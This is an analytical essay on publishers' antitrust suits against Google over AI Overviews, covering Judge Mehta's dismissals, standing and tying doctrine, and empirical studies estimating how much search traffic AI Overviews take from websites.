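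In *Associated General Contractors v. Carpenters* (1983), the Supreme Court gave judges several more factors to consider when deciding who can bring an antitrust suit. Carpenters' unions in California said an association of building contractors had pressed landowners and others to hire non-union firms. The Court held that the unions could not sue, because they were neither customers nor competitors in the construction business and the firms that lost contracts were better placed to bring a case. The Court also considered how direct the unions' injury was, how much guesswork it would take to calculate their damages, and whether several plaintiffs might collect for the same loss.

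*Blue Shield v. McCready* (1982) is more helpful to publishers. Carol McCready's health insurer paid for therapy from psychiatrists, but not from psychologists unless they billed through a physician. She saw a psychologist and had to pay the bill herself. She alleged that the insurer and a group of psychiatrists had conspired to keep psychologists out of the market. Psychologists were the target, but the Court let McCready sue because the alleged conspirators meant to hurt psychologists by refusing to reimburse their patients. The Court said her loss was "inextricably intertwined" with theirs. In the ferry example, the bakery would have a much better case if the monopolist had attacked the competing ferry by forcing the bakery to stop supplying it.

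However, McCready was also a customer in the market for therapy, and lower courts disagree about how far the decision in her case helps plaintiffs who were not customers in the affected market.

### Helena World Chronicle v. Google

Helena World Chronicle LLC and Emmerich Newspapers sued Google on 11 December 2023, five months before AI Overviews launched. They hoped to represent every American publisher of online text news that Google had indexed since November 2019. Helena World Chronicle publishes a 155-year-old Arkansas newspaper and a smaller online title. Emmerich, in Mississippi, has 25 print newspapers and 22 websites, according to *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers* (Tobitt, 2026).

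Their complaint covered more than AI. For example, they alleged that the Helena company had obtained police body-camera footage through a public records request, and that Google sent people looking for it to a copy on YouTube, which Google owns. Besides damages, the publishers wanted the right to leave AI Overviews without being demoted in search, and a requirement that Google get their consent before training AI on their articles, PPC Land (2026) reported.

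Mehta dismissed all five counts on 20 March 2026, and explained why in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*.

The newspapers first argued that they were suppliers to the search market because they provided articles for Google's index. Mehta accepted that suppliers can sometimes sue, for instance when buyers form a cartel to push down the prices they pay. But the newspapers complained that Google had weakened other search engines, which left publishers with nobody else to bargain with. On that account, competition had suffered among search engines, while the newspapers had lost profits and licence fees in news publishing, which put them in much the same position as the bakery.

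Mehta relied on a 2010 appeals court decision involving West Penn Allegheny, a Pittsburgh hospital group. Under that decision, a supplier does not suffer antitrust injury just because competition declines in the market it supplies. But the same court let West Penn sue over low payments that it blamed on a conspiracy between an insurer and a competing hospital, so a supplier can sue if the illegal conduct itself consists of underpaying it. The newspapers did little to develop such an argument, and Mehta remarked that they "offer little in response" to Google on this point.

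The newspapers also argued that they were purchasers because they bought search traffic and paid for it with content. Mehta objected that traffic could not be both what they bought and what they paid with. This objection seems mistaken, because the newspapers' theory was that they paid with their articles, not with traffic.

His other, much stronger objection was that the complaint contained no facts showing that Google sold places in its ordinary results for money or content. The complaint even called the publishers "unwitting suppliers", which is hard to reconcile with a purchase. The nearest thing to a contract in the case was a licence that publishers had to grant before using some of Google's tools for managing their presence in search. It gave Google permanent, free use of whatever they submitted but did not promise them any visitors.

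Mehta dismissed the monopoly maintenance claim for lack of standing. He dismissed a claim against Google's default deal with Apple for the same reason, although that deal was among those he had ruled illegal in 2024.

The newspapers also accused Google of monopolising online news, or trying to, and put its market share at 66%. That was Google and YouTube's combined share of all American visits to 215 "news sites" between March 2023 and March 2024. The list also included Reddit, Facebook and Instagram.

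Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful". The figure included people watching old music videos on YouTube as news readers. It also included people who typed "Amazon" into Google to reach Amazon, and searches for a particular website make up nearly 12% of Google's queries. It seemed to leave out everyone who read the news in an app. Mehta replied "Maybe, maybe not" when the newspapers argued that Google would still dominate on a corrected count.

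They had also conceded that it was "relatively easy to enter the online news market". This weakened their claim because a large market share gives a company little lasting power if newcomers can easily take its customers. Mehta was probably right to reject the claim, even at this early stage. He had not demanded precise figures in the past. In 2024 he let *Fotobom v. Google*, a case about keyboard apps on Android phones, go ahead based on download numbers and other signs of Google's share, though he thought it a "close call".

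The newspapers first claimed that Google tied search traffic to the supply of news content. Mehta saw a single exchange of traffic for content, in which Google was, if anything, the buyer of the supposedly tied product. He cited the leading antitrust treatise, by Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp, which says courts have tended to regard such demands as "hard bargaining". He added in a footnote that the demand might not harm competition, because Bing and DuckDuckGo could collect the same articles.

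The newspapers' lawyers then said they had meant to name AI Overviews as the tied product. Mehta held that they could not rewrite the claim in a brief, and that AI Overviews were part of Google Search in any case. He also considered Google's Gemini chatbot as the tied product, but rejected that version because publishers did not buy Gemini either. PPC Land called his comments on Gemini an "instruction manual" for future plaintiffs, which seems optimistic given that rejection.

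**Time limits.** The remaining claims challenged Google's purchases of Android in 2005, YouTube in 2006 and the AI company DeepMind in 2014. A private plaintiff has four years to seek damages over a merger, normally counted from the date of the deal. The newspapers argued that the four-year period had restarted in 2023, when Google added generative AI to these businesses. Some courts have allowed this when a company puts what it bought to a genuinely new use, but Mehta held that adding AI summaries to YouTube's videos did not qualify. The deals "may very well have been anticompetitive", he wrote, but the newspapers were 10 to 20 years too late. This part of the ruling did not obviously threaten Penske's or Chegg's case, since both had sued within about 16 months of the launch of AI Overviews.

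The order was final, so the newspapers had 30 days to appeal. Dudley (2026) wrote in *Publishers lose Google case, for now* that Andrew Bagley, the Helena company's publisher, had lost "at least in round one". It is unclear whether the newspapers appealed.

### Why Penske and Chegg thought their cases were different

Penske and Chegg asked Mehta for oral argument after the *Helena* ruling, as MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* reported. Penske had a better-developed case than the newspapers. It had explicitly pleaded reciprocal dealing, whereas the newspapers had called their claim tying and Mehta had told them it was really about a sale conditioned on "the reciprocal supply" of something else. Penske had also alleged separate markets for publishers' content, in which it was a seller and Google an underpaying buyer. If Google had restrained competition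 in those markets, Penske's injury would have occurred in the same markets as the restraint, as antitrust standing generally requires.

Penske could also answer Mehta's footnote about Bing and DuckDuckGo with its argument that free articles gave Google a cost advantage over its AI competitors. Digital Content Next endorsed that argument after the August hearing.

Penske Media Corporation offered three grounds for standing to bring its monopoly maintenance claim. It said it both supplied content for search and purchased search traffic, the combination that failed in *Helena*. Alternatively, it relied on *McCready*, and it also argued that the factors in *Associated General Contractors* favoured it.

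*McCready* was probably the most promising of these, but it fit only part of the case. Google did not need to hurt publishers to pay Apple for default placement, so publishers' losses were at most a consequence of those payments. The argument is stronger if Google keeps AI competitors weak by taking publishers' articles without paying. Penske's lost fees would then be the means of harming those competitors, like McCready's unreimbursed therapy bills. But that would be a new violation, which Mehta had not found in 2024 and Penske would have to prove itself.

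Some of the considerations in *Associated General Contractors* weigh against letting Penske sue. Companies such as Microsoft, which compete with Google in search, are more direct victims of its monopoly and can afford to sue. Calculating Penske's damages would also require much guesswork about what Google would have paid, and how many visitors it would have sent, if it had faced several strong competitors. Another consideration favours Penske, since there is little risk of two plaintiffs collecting for the same loss. Microsoft could not claim *Variety*'s licence fees.

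Mehta dismissed the monopoly maintenance claims in September along with the rest. Press and legal accounts of that ruling focus on the missing agreement and barely cover standing, but his other conclusions weakened these claims. If Google does not sell traffic, Penske cannot be a buyer of it. As a supplier to Google's search engine, Penske would still have had to persuade Mehta either to depart from his reasoning in *Helena* or to accept its argument from *McCready*.

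### Can there be a market in search traffic if nobody sells it?

Economists often define a market by imagining that one company controls the whole supply of a product. If that company could profitably raise the price by about 5%, because too few buyers would switch to something else, the product is its own market. The test is awkward to apply to search referral traffic because the traffic has a price of zero, and a 5% increase would leave it at zero.

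A free product can still have a market, though. People don't pay to use Google's search engine, and Mehta accepted in 2024 that general search was a market. When there is no price to raise, economists can ask whether customers would switch if the product got slightly worse. By that test, a market in search traffic looks plausible. Emmerich's largest sources of search traffic after Google were DuckDuckGo, with 0.17%, and Brave, with 0.15%, so it could hardly have switched if Google had sent it slightly fewer visitors. Some search traffic also has a price, because advertisers pay Google when people click on their ads in the results.

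But those advertisements also help Google. It sells the paid links and gives the ordinary ones away, choosing the ordinary ones for their usefulness to the person searching. A publisher that relies on ordinary links is like a café opposite a railway station. The café may depend on passengers and would suffer if the railway moved the exit, but the railway is not selling it customers, whereas a shopping centre that charges a café rent is more or less selling it access to shoppers.

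Penske thought Google supplied publishers with readers in exchange for their articles. Mehta saw less of an exchange, writing in *Helena* that publishers make their pages available "in the hope" that users will click. The dispute over this market therefore largely repeated the dispute over whether there was an agreement. On his view, a publisher could depend entirely on Google for readers without Google being in the business of selling them.

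### Are publishers suppliers to a monopsony?

Penske Media Corporation argued that Google's search monopoly gave Google "corresponding monopsony power" over publishers' content, which Google had used to set the price at zero.

Antitrust law protects sellers from powerful buyers. In 2022 Florence Pan, a judge on the same court as Mehta, blocked the book publisher Penguin Random House from buying its competitor Simon & Schuster. She found that the merger would probably reduce the advances paid to authors of likely bestsellers. Penske cited this decision, which helps show that weak competition among buyers can harm people who write for a living. But the government brought that case, so Pan did not have to decide whether an author could have sued. The publishers were also clearly buying the authors' books.

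The price of zero is weaker evidence of monopsony than it seems, because Bing has far less power than Google and doesn't pay publishers for ordinary indexing either. Websites generally let small search engines copy their pages because they want people to find their sites. Even if several strong search engines competed, the price of content for an ordinary index might well be zero.

Search engines normally use publishers' content for free, but OpenAI, Amazon and others have paid for content to use in AI. Google is one of several large buyers in AI licensing, so its power over publishers there was much less obvious than its overwhelming power in search.

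Penske answered that Google used its power in search to avoid paying for AI content. The theory is coherent, and Mehta seems to have taken part of it seriously. At the August hearing, he said a market was clearly forming for the content that generative AI needs, according to Kint's posts quoted by Search Engine Journal. But Penske still had to connect the two markets, and it relied mainly on an alleged reciprocal deal that Mehta held did not exist.

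Monopsony can also harm the public by reducing supply. A dairy farmer who is paid too little for milk eventually keeps fewer cows, and Penske predicted that underpaid publishers would produce less journalism. Google's lawyers told Mehta in August that eventual harm to publishers was "way too speculative", Digital Content Next reported. Penske's prediction is reasonable, but the effect of Google using publishers' content for AI without paying would be hard to separate from the other reasons publishers have been cutting staff.

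### The claims about online publishing

Penske's last two antitrust claims were that Google had used its power in search to gain an advantage in online publishing, and that it was trying to monopolise that market. The first claim, called monopoly leveraging, was once easier to bring. In *Berkey Photo v. Kodak* (1979), an appeals court in New York said that a monopolist could break the law by using its power in one market to gain a competitive advantage in another, even if it never came close to monopolising the second.

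The Supreme Court has since closed off most of that route. In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), it held that attempted monopolisation requires anticompetitive conduct, intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. In a footnote to *Trinko* (2004), it said that a leveraging claim also requires a dangerous probability of monopolising the second market. Penske therefore had to show, for both claims, that Google was close to dominating online publishing. There is no fixed market-share threshold, but one federal appeals court has said that attempted monopolisation claims should presumptively fail if the defendant's share is below 30%.

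Google called the alleged market implausibly broad, according to The Fashion Law. The criticism was fair, because a market normally consists of products that buyers regard as substitutes, and someone who wants *Variety*'s review of a film will not accept a physics solution from Chegg instead. Courts sometimes group products that are not substitutes, such as a hospital's many treatments, when the same organisations provide them under similar conditions. But a film magazine and a homework service have different competitors and costs.

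The broad market also made it harder to show that Google was near a monopoly, because every news site, magazine and reference work online counted as a competitor. A narrower market in entertainment news would have reduced some of this difficulty, but Penske would then have needed to know how much entertainment news people read on Google. Penske's figure for searches that end without a click didn't measure this, because it included people checking the weather and left out everyone who goes straight to a publisher's site.

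Mehta dismissed both claims. Campbell (2026) summarised the outcome in *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*, writing that Google may have a monopoly in search but that neither company made a compelling case that Google was leveraging it. In *Helena*, Mehta had been willing to assume that online news was a proper market and still found no plausible evidence that Google dominated it. A publisher bringing such a claim again would need a real estimate of how much reading now happens on Google's own pages, and some reason to think that other publishers could not win those readers back.

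## Whether AI Overviews are a separate product from Google Search

Penske's claim that Google tied AI Overviews to search concerned the people who search, so it did not depend on a bargain with publishers. Judge Mehta rejected the claim because he saw AI Overviews and search as a single product. He was probably right if AI Overviews are considered only as the box at the top of Google's results page. His conclusion is weaker if the product is AI-written answers in general, which people also get from ChatGPT and other services.

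### How courts count products

A court hearing a tying claim first has to decide whether the seller has joined two products or sold one. Most things on sale are combinations of parts. Shoe shops sell shoes in pairs, for example, and cars come with steering wheels. If each part counted as a separate product, every powerful manufacturer would be tying.

The leading case is *Jefferson Parish v. Hyde* (1984). A hospital near New Orleans had given one firm all its anaesthesia work. Edwin Hyde, an anaesthesiologist outside the firm, said the hospital was tying anaesthesia to the use of its operating rooms. The hospital answered that it sold a single package. The Supreme Court held that whether there are one or two products depends on "the character of the demand", not on how closely two things work together. Patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anaesthesiologist, and patients paid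 for anaesthesia separately, so there were two products. Hyde still lost, because the hospital did not have enough market power to force the package on its patients.

In *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), the Supreme Court treated anaesthesia and surgery as separate products because people wanted to choose who supplied the anaesthesia, even though hardly anyone wants it without an operation. The Court applied the same idea in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), asking whether enough customers wanted two things separately for it to be efficient to supply them that way. It noted that cameras and film are separate products even though each is useless without the other.

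Separate products are harder to identify in software, because a company can merge two programs so thoroughly that it is difficult to say where one ends. In the 2001 Microsoft case, the appeals court in Washington worried that the demand test relies on past demand. When a company first builds a web browser into an operating system, all the evidence comes from a time when people got the two separately. The test could therefore count against a combination that customers would come to prefer. This was one reason the court wanted the trial judge to weigh the harms and benefits of Microsoft's tie, but the government dropped the claim.

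The court also suggested looking at companies without market power. They can't force a bundle on anyone, so if all of them sell two things together, customers probably see the combination as one product. Microsoft's competitors often included browsers with their operating systems, but Microsoft was unusual in stopping customers from removing its browser.

### Penske's argument for two products

Penske Media Corporation argued that search and AI Overviews have opposite purposes, because a search engine sends people to other websites while an AI Overview is meant to keep them on Google's page. It also argued that Google had run a search engine for years without AI Overviews, and that companies such as OpenAI offered AI answers without a general search engine. Penske added that AI Mode gave Google's users AI answers outside the ordinary results page.

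Penske also cited Mehta's words from the government's case. In September 2025 he had called generative AI products a "competitive threat" to traditional search engines, and that December he wrote that the two were "not completely interchangeable". Penske took this to mean that he already regarded them as separate products.

The remarks help Penske less than they appear to. A competitive threat to Google Search would come mainly from chatbots like ChatGPT, which people can use instead of Google. AI Overviews appear inside Google Search and help it compete with those chatbots. The September 2025 opinion also referred to AI Overviews specifically as a "search feature".

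Penske's stronger argument was that Mehta should not decide the question yet, because whether people want two things separately is normally a question of fact. Google had said that other search engines also combined their results with AI answers, but Penske objected that this claim was disputed and outside the complaint. Penske said that some search engines had no AI answers and that DuckDuckGo let people turn them off. If so, Google resembled Microsoft in the browser case, because both offered a combination that competitors also offered but made it harder to refuse.

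DuckDuckGo's setting is weaker evidence about competition, however. In *Jefferson Parish*, the Supreme Court said that forcing buyers to accept a product they would not have bought from anyone takes no business from other sellers. A searcher who dislikes all AI answers is not choosing between Google's answer and someone else's. Penske needed to point to searchers who would otherwise have read *Billboard* or asked another AI service.

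### The Yelp ruling

Penske's best recent authority was a lawsuit by Yelp, the business-review site. Yelp claimed that Google used its power in general search to make people use its own local search product, which shows nearby businesses such as restaurants and plumbers. Susan van Keulen, a federal magistrate judge in San Jose, first dismissed this tying claim because it was filed too late. She let an amended version go ahead on 22 October 2025, according to MLex's *Yelp's US tying claim against Google survives motion to dismiss* (2025).

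Google's local results, like AI Overviews, appear without a separate request. In Yelp's antitrust case, Van Keulen saw "nothing inherently incognizable" about a tying claim over a product that appears automatically, as quoted in Android Headlines' *Yelp wins key ruling in its antitrust battle with Google*. She found it plausible that Google coerced users through its terms of service. Penske said the same terms stopped people from altering the results page to remove AI Overviews. Yelp also argued that many people read Google's local results without clicking on anything, and Penske made the same argument about AI answers.

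Wilts (2026), in *Chegg, Penske lean on Yelp case in bid to keep Google antitrust*, reported in May that Chegg and Penske both relied on the Yelp case after Mehta dismissed *Helena*. But Penske's brief had cited the Yelp ruling mainly on coercion, not to argue that search and AI Overviews were separate products. That question was easier for Yelp, which could point to its own business as evidence of separate demand, because people already open its app to find restaurants without using a general search engine.

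Van Keulen's ruling did not bind Mehta, who sits in a different federal district. It was also only a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so Yelp still had to prove its case.

### Google's argument for one product

Google argued that AI Overviews were part of Google Search because they were another way of showing search results. Its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* calls them a "core Google Search feature". On this view, people want an answer and do not care whether it comes from a link, a box of facts or a few sentences written by an AI model.

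The same help page describes a "Web" filter, which users can select after searching to see only text links. The filter weakens Penske's claim that Google did not offer search without AI Overviews. It also suggests that Google could separate AI Overviews from search quite easily. Still, users have to know that the filter exists, and an AI Overview may already have appeared by the time they select it.

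Google also objected more broadly that there could be no tying without a transaction, according to The Fashion Law. Searchers pay nothing for Google's results or AI Overviews, and can scroll past an answer they don't want. This objection seems weaker to me than the argument about separate products, since Microsoft also gave its browser away, but offering people a free item they can ignore in a second compels them only mildly.

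### Mehta's answer

Mehta explained his reasoning in a footnote to the March 2026 *Helena* opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He found it "hard to imagine" that people wanted one type of Google result separately from Google Search as a whole. A results page may contain links, advertisements, maps and an AI Overview, and users want whatever mixture best answers their question. If AI Overviews were a separate product, he wrote, "then so is potentially every other type of search result Google delivers".

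The *Helena* newspapers' complaint called AI Overviews a search feature and did little more than assert that it was a separate product, which made their argument easy for Mehta to reject. Penske gave reasons, but in September Mehta also rejected the tying argument in its case because the plaintiffs had not shown that AI Overviews was a separate product, according to 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, an article in the Japanese trade publication Media Innovation.

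In his March ruling, Mehta wrote that the Gemini chatbot "may very well be a separate product", and he rejected the claim involving Gemini on other grounds. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Publishers' AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google* (2026) overstated the holding when it reported that the newspapers had failed to establish that either AI Overviews or Gemini was separate from search.

Mehta's warning about every other type of result matters in practice because Google constantly changes its results page. But the demand test can produce different outcomes for different types of result, so treating one as a separate product would not automatically make the rest separate. Van Keulen had already allowed a claim about one type of result to proceed five months before Mehta wrote the footnote.

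Mehta also judged users' preferences by what he found hard to imagine, without evidence from users. Google could presumably measure what people do when an AI Overview is missing, including whether they click on a publisher's link, search again or leave for a chatbot. That data might have supported Google, but it would have been a better basis for the decision.

### Comparing the parts of the results page

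The two useful questions in deciding whether a feature is a separate product are whether people want to choose its supplier and whether anyone supplies it separately from a search engine.

| Feature | Do people want to choose the supplier? | Does anyone supply it apart from search? |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet under a link | No | No |
| Map box | Yes, for maps and local reviews | Yes, in map and review apps |
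| AI Overview | Not clearly for the box, but yes for AI answers | Not the box, but other companies supply AI answers |
| AI Mode | Probably | Partly, since it has its own page but belongs to Search |
| Gemini | Yes | Yes, in its own app and website |

A snippet is clearly part of Google Search rather than a separate product. It helps people decide whether to click a link, and they don't look for another company's two-line description of the same page.

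The map box is much closer to a separate product. A person who searches for a dentist may see a map with three local practices, but could also have opened Google Maps, Apple Maps or Yelp. Being a separate product would not make the box illegal. In 2016 the High Court in London rejected a claim by the British map website Streetmap over Google putting its own map at the top of the results. The judge considered the effect on online maps as a distinct market, but found that the box was unlikely to have appreciably harmed competition there and was justified anyway.

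Whether an AI Overview is a separate product depends on how one describes it. If the product is the box that appears on the results page, there is little sign of separate demand for it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in July 2025 that AI Overviews had two billion monthly users, but The Star's column *Google is reaping rewards of its unfair AI advantage* (2025) objected that "No one consciously uses AI Overviews". People search as they always have, and the box appears. This supports Google's position that Search and AI Overviews are one product, though it also supports Penske's complaint that users never chose the feature.

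If the product is an AI-written answer based on web pages, there is plenty of demand for it separate from search. People go to ChatGPT and Perplexity for such answers, and in late 2022 a developer released a browser extension that put ChatGPT's answers beside Google's results. Using that extension is fairly close to a patient choosing an outside anaesthesiologist. In *Jefferson Parish*, the Court asked about demand for anaesthesia, not for the hospital's own anaesthesia department, which suggests that the broader description of the product is right.

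But under the broader description, in which Google ties AI answers to search, the companies most obviously shut out are other suppliers of AI answers, such as OpenAI and Perplexity. Penske said instead that the tie harmed competition in online publishing, and cited a projection that publishers could lose up to $2 billion in advertising revenue. An article in *Variety* does compete with an AI Overview for some readers, but even if Penske had won the argument about separate products, it would still have had to prove that articles and AI Overviews belonged in the same market.

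The Gemini app passes both tests easily because people open it deliberately and Google supplies it outside Search. However, nobody has to use the app to search on Google, so a claim that Google ties the app to Search would fail for a different reason.

### Whether AI Mode would be different

AI Mode falls between an AI Overview and Gemini. It is easier to describe as a separate product than an AI Overview is, because it has its own page and people can choose it and compare it with ChatGPT.

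Google still regards AI Mode as part of Search. In an interview covered by PPC Land's *Google's Liz Reid on why search won't die when AI answers everything*, Reid, who runs Search, said that the Gemini app leaned more towards productivity and creation, while Search was about information and surfacing material from the web. The article observed that AI Mode and Gemini increasingly look like the same product from the outside. A court applying *Jefferson Parish* would care more about how people use AI Mode than about which team at Google runs it.

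A plaintiff bringing a tying claim over AI Mode would have trouble proving compulsion, at least while people can use ordinary search and ignore AI Mode. The claim would be stronger if Google sent every search to AI Mode and offered no practical way back to the ordinary results. Google would then reply that AI Mode had become its search engine, so there was again only one product.

No court appears to have decided whether AI Mode is separate from Google Search. Penske mentioned AI Mode only as evidence about AI Overviews, and Mehta's discussion of tying in *Helena* covered AI Overviews and Gemini. A future plaintiff could therefore raise the question without overturning his ruling on AI Overviews. It would still have to explain why AI Mode, a page within Google Search, is more than another way of showing results.

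## What is known about lost traffic

Mehta did not have to decide whether AI Overviews reduced traffic to publishers' sites, because the claims failed even assuming they did. The ruling left open the question in the title of Rao's (2026) report on it, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* Montti (2026), in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, saw the ruling as showing a gap between concerns about monopoly power and what federal law covers.

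The traffic evidence will matter more in any later case that survives a motion to dismiss, because the publisher will have to prove its losses and show that Google caused them. Lawmakers also need to know how large the losses are before deciding how to respond. The evidence has improved a lot since Penske and Chegg sued. It now shows fairly clearly that AI Overviews reduce clicks, by roughly 40% on the searches where they appear. The loss of total traffic is considerably smaller and varies widely between websites.

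### Where Penske's figures came from

Penske Media Corporation cited three outside figures in its February 2026 brief: a 34.5% lower click rate for the top search result when an AI Overview appears, 60% of searches ending without a click, and 83% of searches with an AI Overview ending without a click. Only the first is an estimate of how AI Overviews affect clicks.

The 34.5% figure comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells search analytics software. PPC Land traces it to an April 2025 analysis of 300,000 search terms, in which Ahrefs compared terms that triggered an AI Overview with similar terms that did not. The figure applies to the top-ranked search result, so it doesn't mean that websites in general lost a third of their visitors. Ahrefs repeated the study in February 2026 and put the reduction at 58%.

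The 60% figure comes from the consulting firm Bain and covers all kinds of Google searches, including many that would end without a click anyway, such as checks on the weather. The research firm SparkToro more recently used Similarweb's data to estimate that up to 68% of American searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

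Similarweb reports that 83% of searches with an AI Overview end without a click. The useful comparison is with the same searches without an overview. In the experiment described below, 54% of such searches ended without a click even when the researchers hid the AI Overview.

Penske also said its own click rates had fallen as Google showed AI Overviews on more of the searches leading to its sites. It quoted a Google engineer who acknowledged that direct answers on the results page "reduce search referral traffic". The remark is useful evidence because it comes from inside Google, but it does not quantify the reduction.

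Other figures from the search industry are larger. The marketing agency Seer Interactive studied 42 client organisations and found that click rates on searches with AI Overviews fell 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. The publisher MailOnline reported a 56% drop, according to Search Engine Land's *Penske Media sues Google, says AI Overviews hurt revenue, traffic*. But Seer found that clicks on paid advertisements fell 68% on the same searches, whereas the experiment found no change in clicks on advertisements. Seer's before-and-after comparison probably also reflects other changes during those 15 months.

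### What Pew saw people do

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, recorded people's web browsing instead of relying on estimates for search terms. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software on their devices. In March 2025 these adults made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview.

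| What users did next | No AI Overview | AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 15% of visits | 8% of visits |
| Ended the browsing session | 16% of visits | 26% of visits |

They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview itself in only about 1% of visits.

Searches with AI Overviews still produced fewer clicks after Pew adjusted for the length and grammar of each query and for each person's general tendency to click, although the difference was somewhat smaller for longer queries. These adjustments matter because Google may show AI Overviews on searches that would have produced fewer clicks anyway. Questions and longer queries are more likely to trigger one, and a person who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not want to read an article.

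These adjustments cannot remove every difference between the two groups of searches, and Chapekis and colleagues say their study cannot show causation. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some participants may not have seen the AI Overview that Pew recorded. Google objected that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported.

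### The randomised experiment

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that randomly determined who saw AI Overviews. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited American Chrome users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A total of 1,065 people installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in January and February 2026.

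The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. The extension removed every AI Overview for another 374 people and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so knowing what the researchers were testing is unlikely to have affected their behavior.

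AI Overviews appeared, or would have appeared if the extension had not hidden them, on 42% of searches. On those searches, people made 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search when the AI Overview was hidden and 0.38 when it was shown, a reduction of about 38%. The share of those searches ending without a click was 54% when it was hidden and 72% when it was shown. On the remaining searches, where there was nothing to hide, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is consistent with AI Overviews causing the difference.

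In a June revision, the reduction was 39.8%, and the number of searches without a click rose by 34.5%. Ahrefs' figure is also 34.5%, but it measures something else.

The experiment also helps answer the objection to Pew's study. With AI Overviews hidden, people clicked an average of 0.61 times per search that would have had one and 0.66 times per search that would not. Searches that trigger AI Overviews would therefore have produced slightly fewer clicks anyway, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

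The loss of clicks varied with the AI Overview's position on the page. When it would have been at the top, as most were, people made 0.60 clicks per search without it and 0.32 with it. When it appeared lower down, the researchers found no effect. The first ordinary result lost the most, falling from 0.23 clicks per search to 0.12. This drop of almost half lies between Ahrefs' two estimates, which suggests that they were not badly wrong. However, Google chooses where to put each AI Overview, so some of the difference between positions may come from the kinds of question people asked.

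The study covered only people who used Chrome on a desktop computer and agreed to be tracked for money, and they may not search like people on phones. The researchers had planned for about 1,500 participants in the study's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), and a larger sample would have made it easier to detect small changes, such as in clicks on advertisements. The study also lasted only two weeks, which is too short to see people change their habits.

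A more important limit for a court is that the extension removed AI Overviews altogether, so the study shows their effect on websites as a group, but not what *Variety* would gain if Google stopped using *Variety*'s articles and answered from other sources. Agarwal and Sen later wrote that links inside AI Overviews brought only about 8% of all clicks, so publishers are unlikely to receive much traffic from these searches whether they opt in or out. They added that their study does not establish an antitrust violation.

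### Turning a lower click rate into lost traffic

The 38% fall in clicks applies only to affected searches. Most searches in the experiment had no AI Overview, so the total loss of visitors from Google would be smaller than 38%. The April figures can be used to estimate it.

Of 1,000 searches, 420 would trigger an AI Overview. If Google showed no AI Overviews, those 420 searches would produce about 256 clicks, at 0.61 per search. The other 580 would produce about 365, at the control group's rate of 0.63, for a total of about 621 clicks.

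The 420 searches with AI Overviews produce only about 160 clicks, while the other 580 still produce 365. The total is 525, a loss of 96 clicks, or about 15%.

The general formula is:

loss of search traffic = (s × a × d) / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

In this formula, s is the share of searches with an AI Overview, a is the number of clicks each of those searches would otherwise produce, b is the number each other search produces, and d is the fall in clicks when an AI Overview appears. If a and b are about equal, the loss is roughly s × d.

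A website's total traffic falls by even less, because some of its visitors don't come from Google. The table uses the simpler formula with a 38% drop and assumes that Google supplies half of a site's visits, as it roughly did for Penske.

| Searches with an AI Overview | Loss of visits from Google | Loss of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 4% |
| 42% | 16% | 8% |
| 80% | 30% | 15% |

The first row uses the share that Penske gave for its own sites in early 2025. An 8% loss of Google visits is serious for a business with thin margins, but it is far below the 34.5% in Penske's brief. The loss would have grown since then if Google now shows AI Overviews on more of those searches. The estimate assumes that Penske's articles lose clicks at the average rate, but their actual rate could be higher or lower.

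### Wikipedia and Reddit

Researchers have also used the gradual launch of AI Overviews to measure their effect on real websites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examines Wikipedia, which publishes monthly counts of each article's visits from search engines. AI Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not reach Germany and France by default that year, so the study compared about half a million English articles with their German and French versions, before and after the launch.

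Search visits to the English Wikipedia articles fell 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but the researchers estimate that a commercial site losing that many visits would earn $0.9 million to $3.1 million less a month from ads. An earlier version of the study put the decline at about 15%, and other papers still cite that figure.

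The effect is smaller than in the experiment partly because many of the visits did not involve AI Overviews. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed AI Overviews on relatively few searches in 2024. If the whole loss had come from American readers, it would have equaled about 13% of their visits from search.

The method assumes that English traffic would otherwise have followed the same path as German and French traffic. The researchers found no clear evidence against this assumption in the data from before the launch, but their result holds only if any departure from it is modest. A comparison with Japanese articles showed a much larger decline of 16.5%, but it covered a shorter period and a less similar audience. The direction of the effect therefore seems more certain than its exact size.

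AI Overviews appear to have increased activity on Reddit. Google bars them from citing sexually explicit Reddit communities but still lists those communities in ordinary search results. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) used this rule to compare the excluded communities with the rest of Reddit, across 105,012 communities in total. After Google expanded AI Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments rose 12.0% and the number of commenters rose 12.4% in the other communities, relative to the excluded ones.

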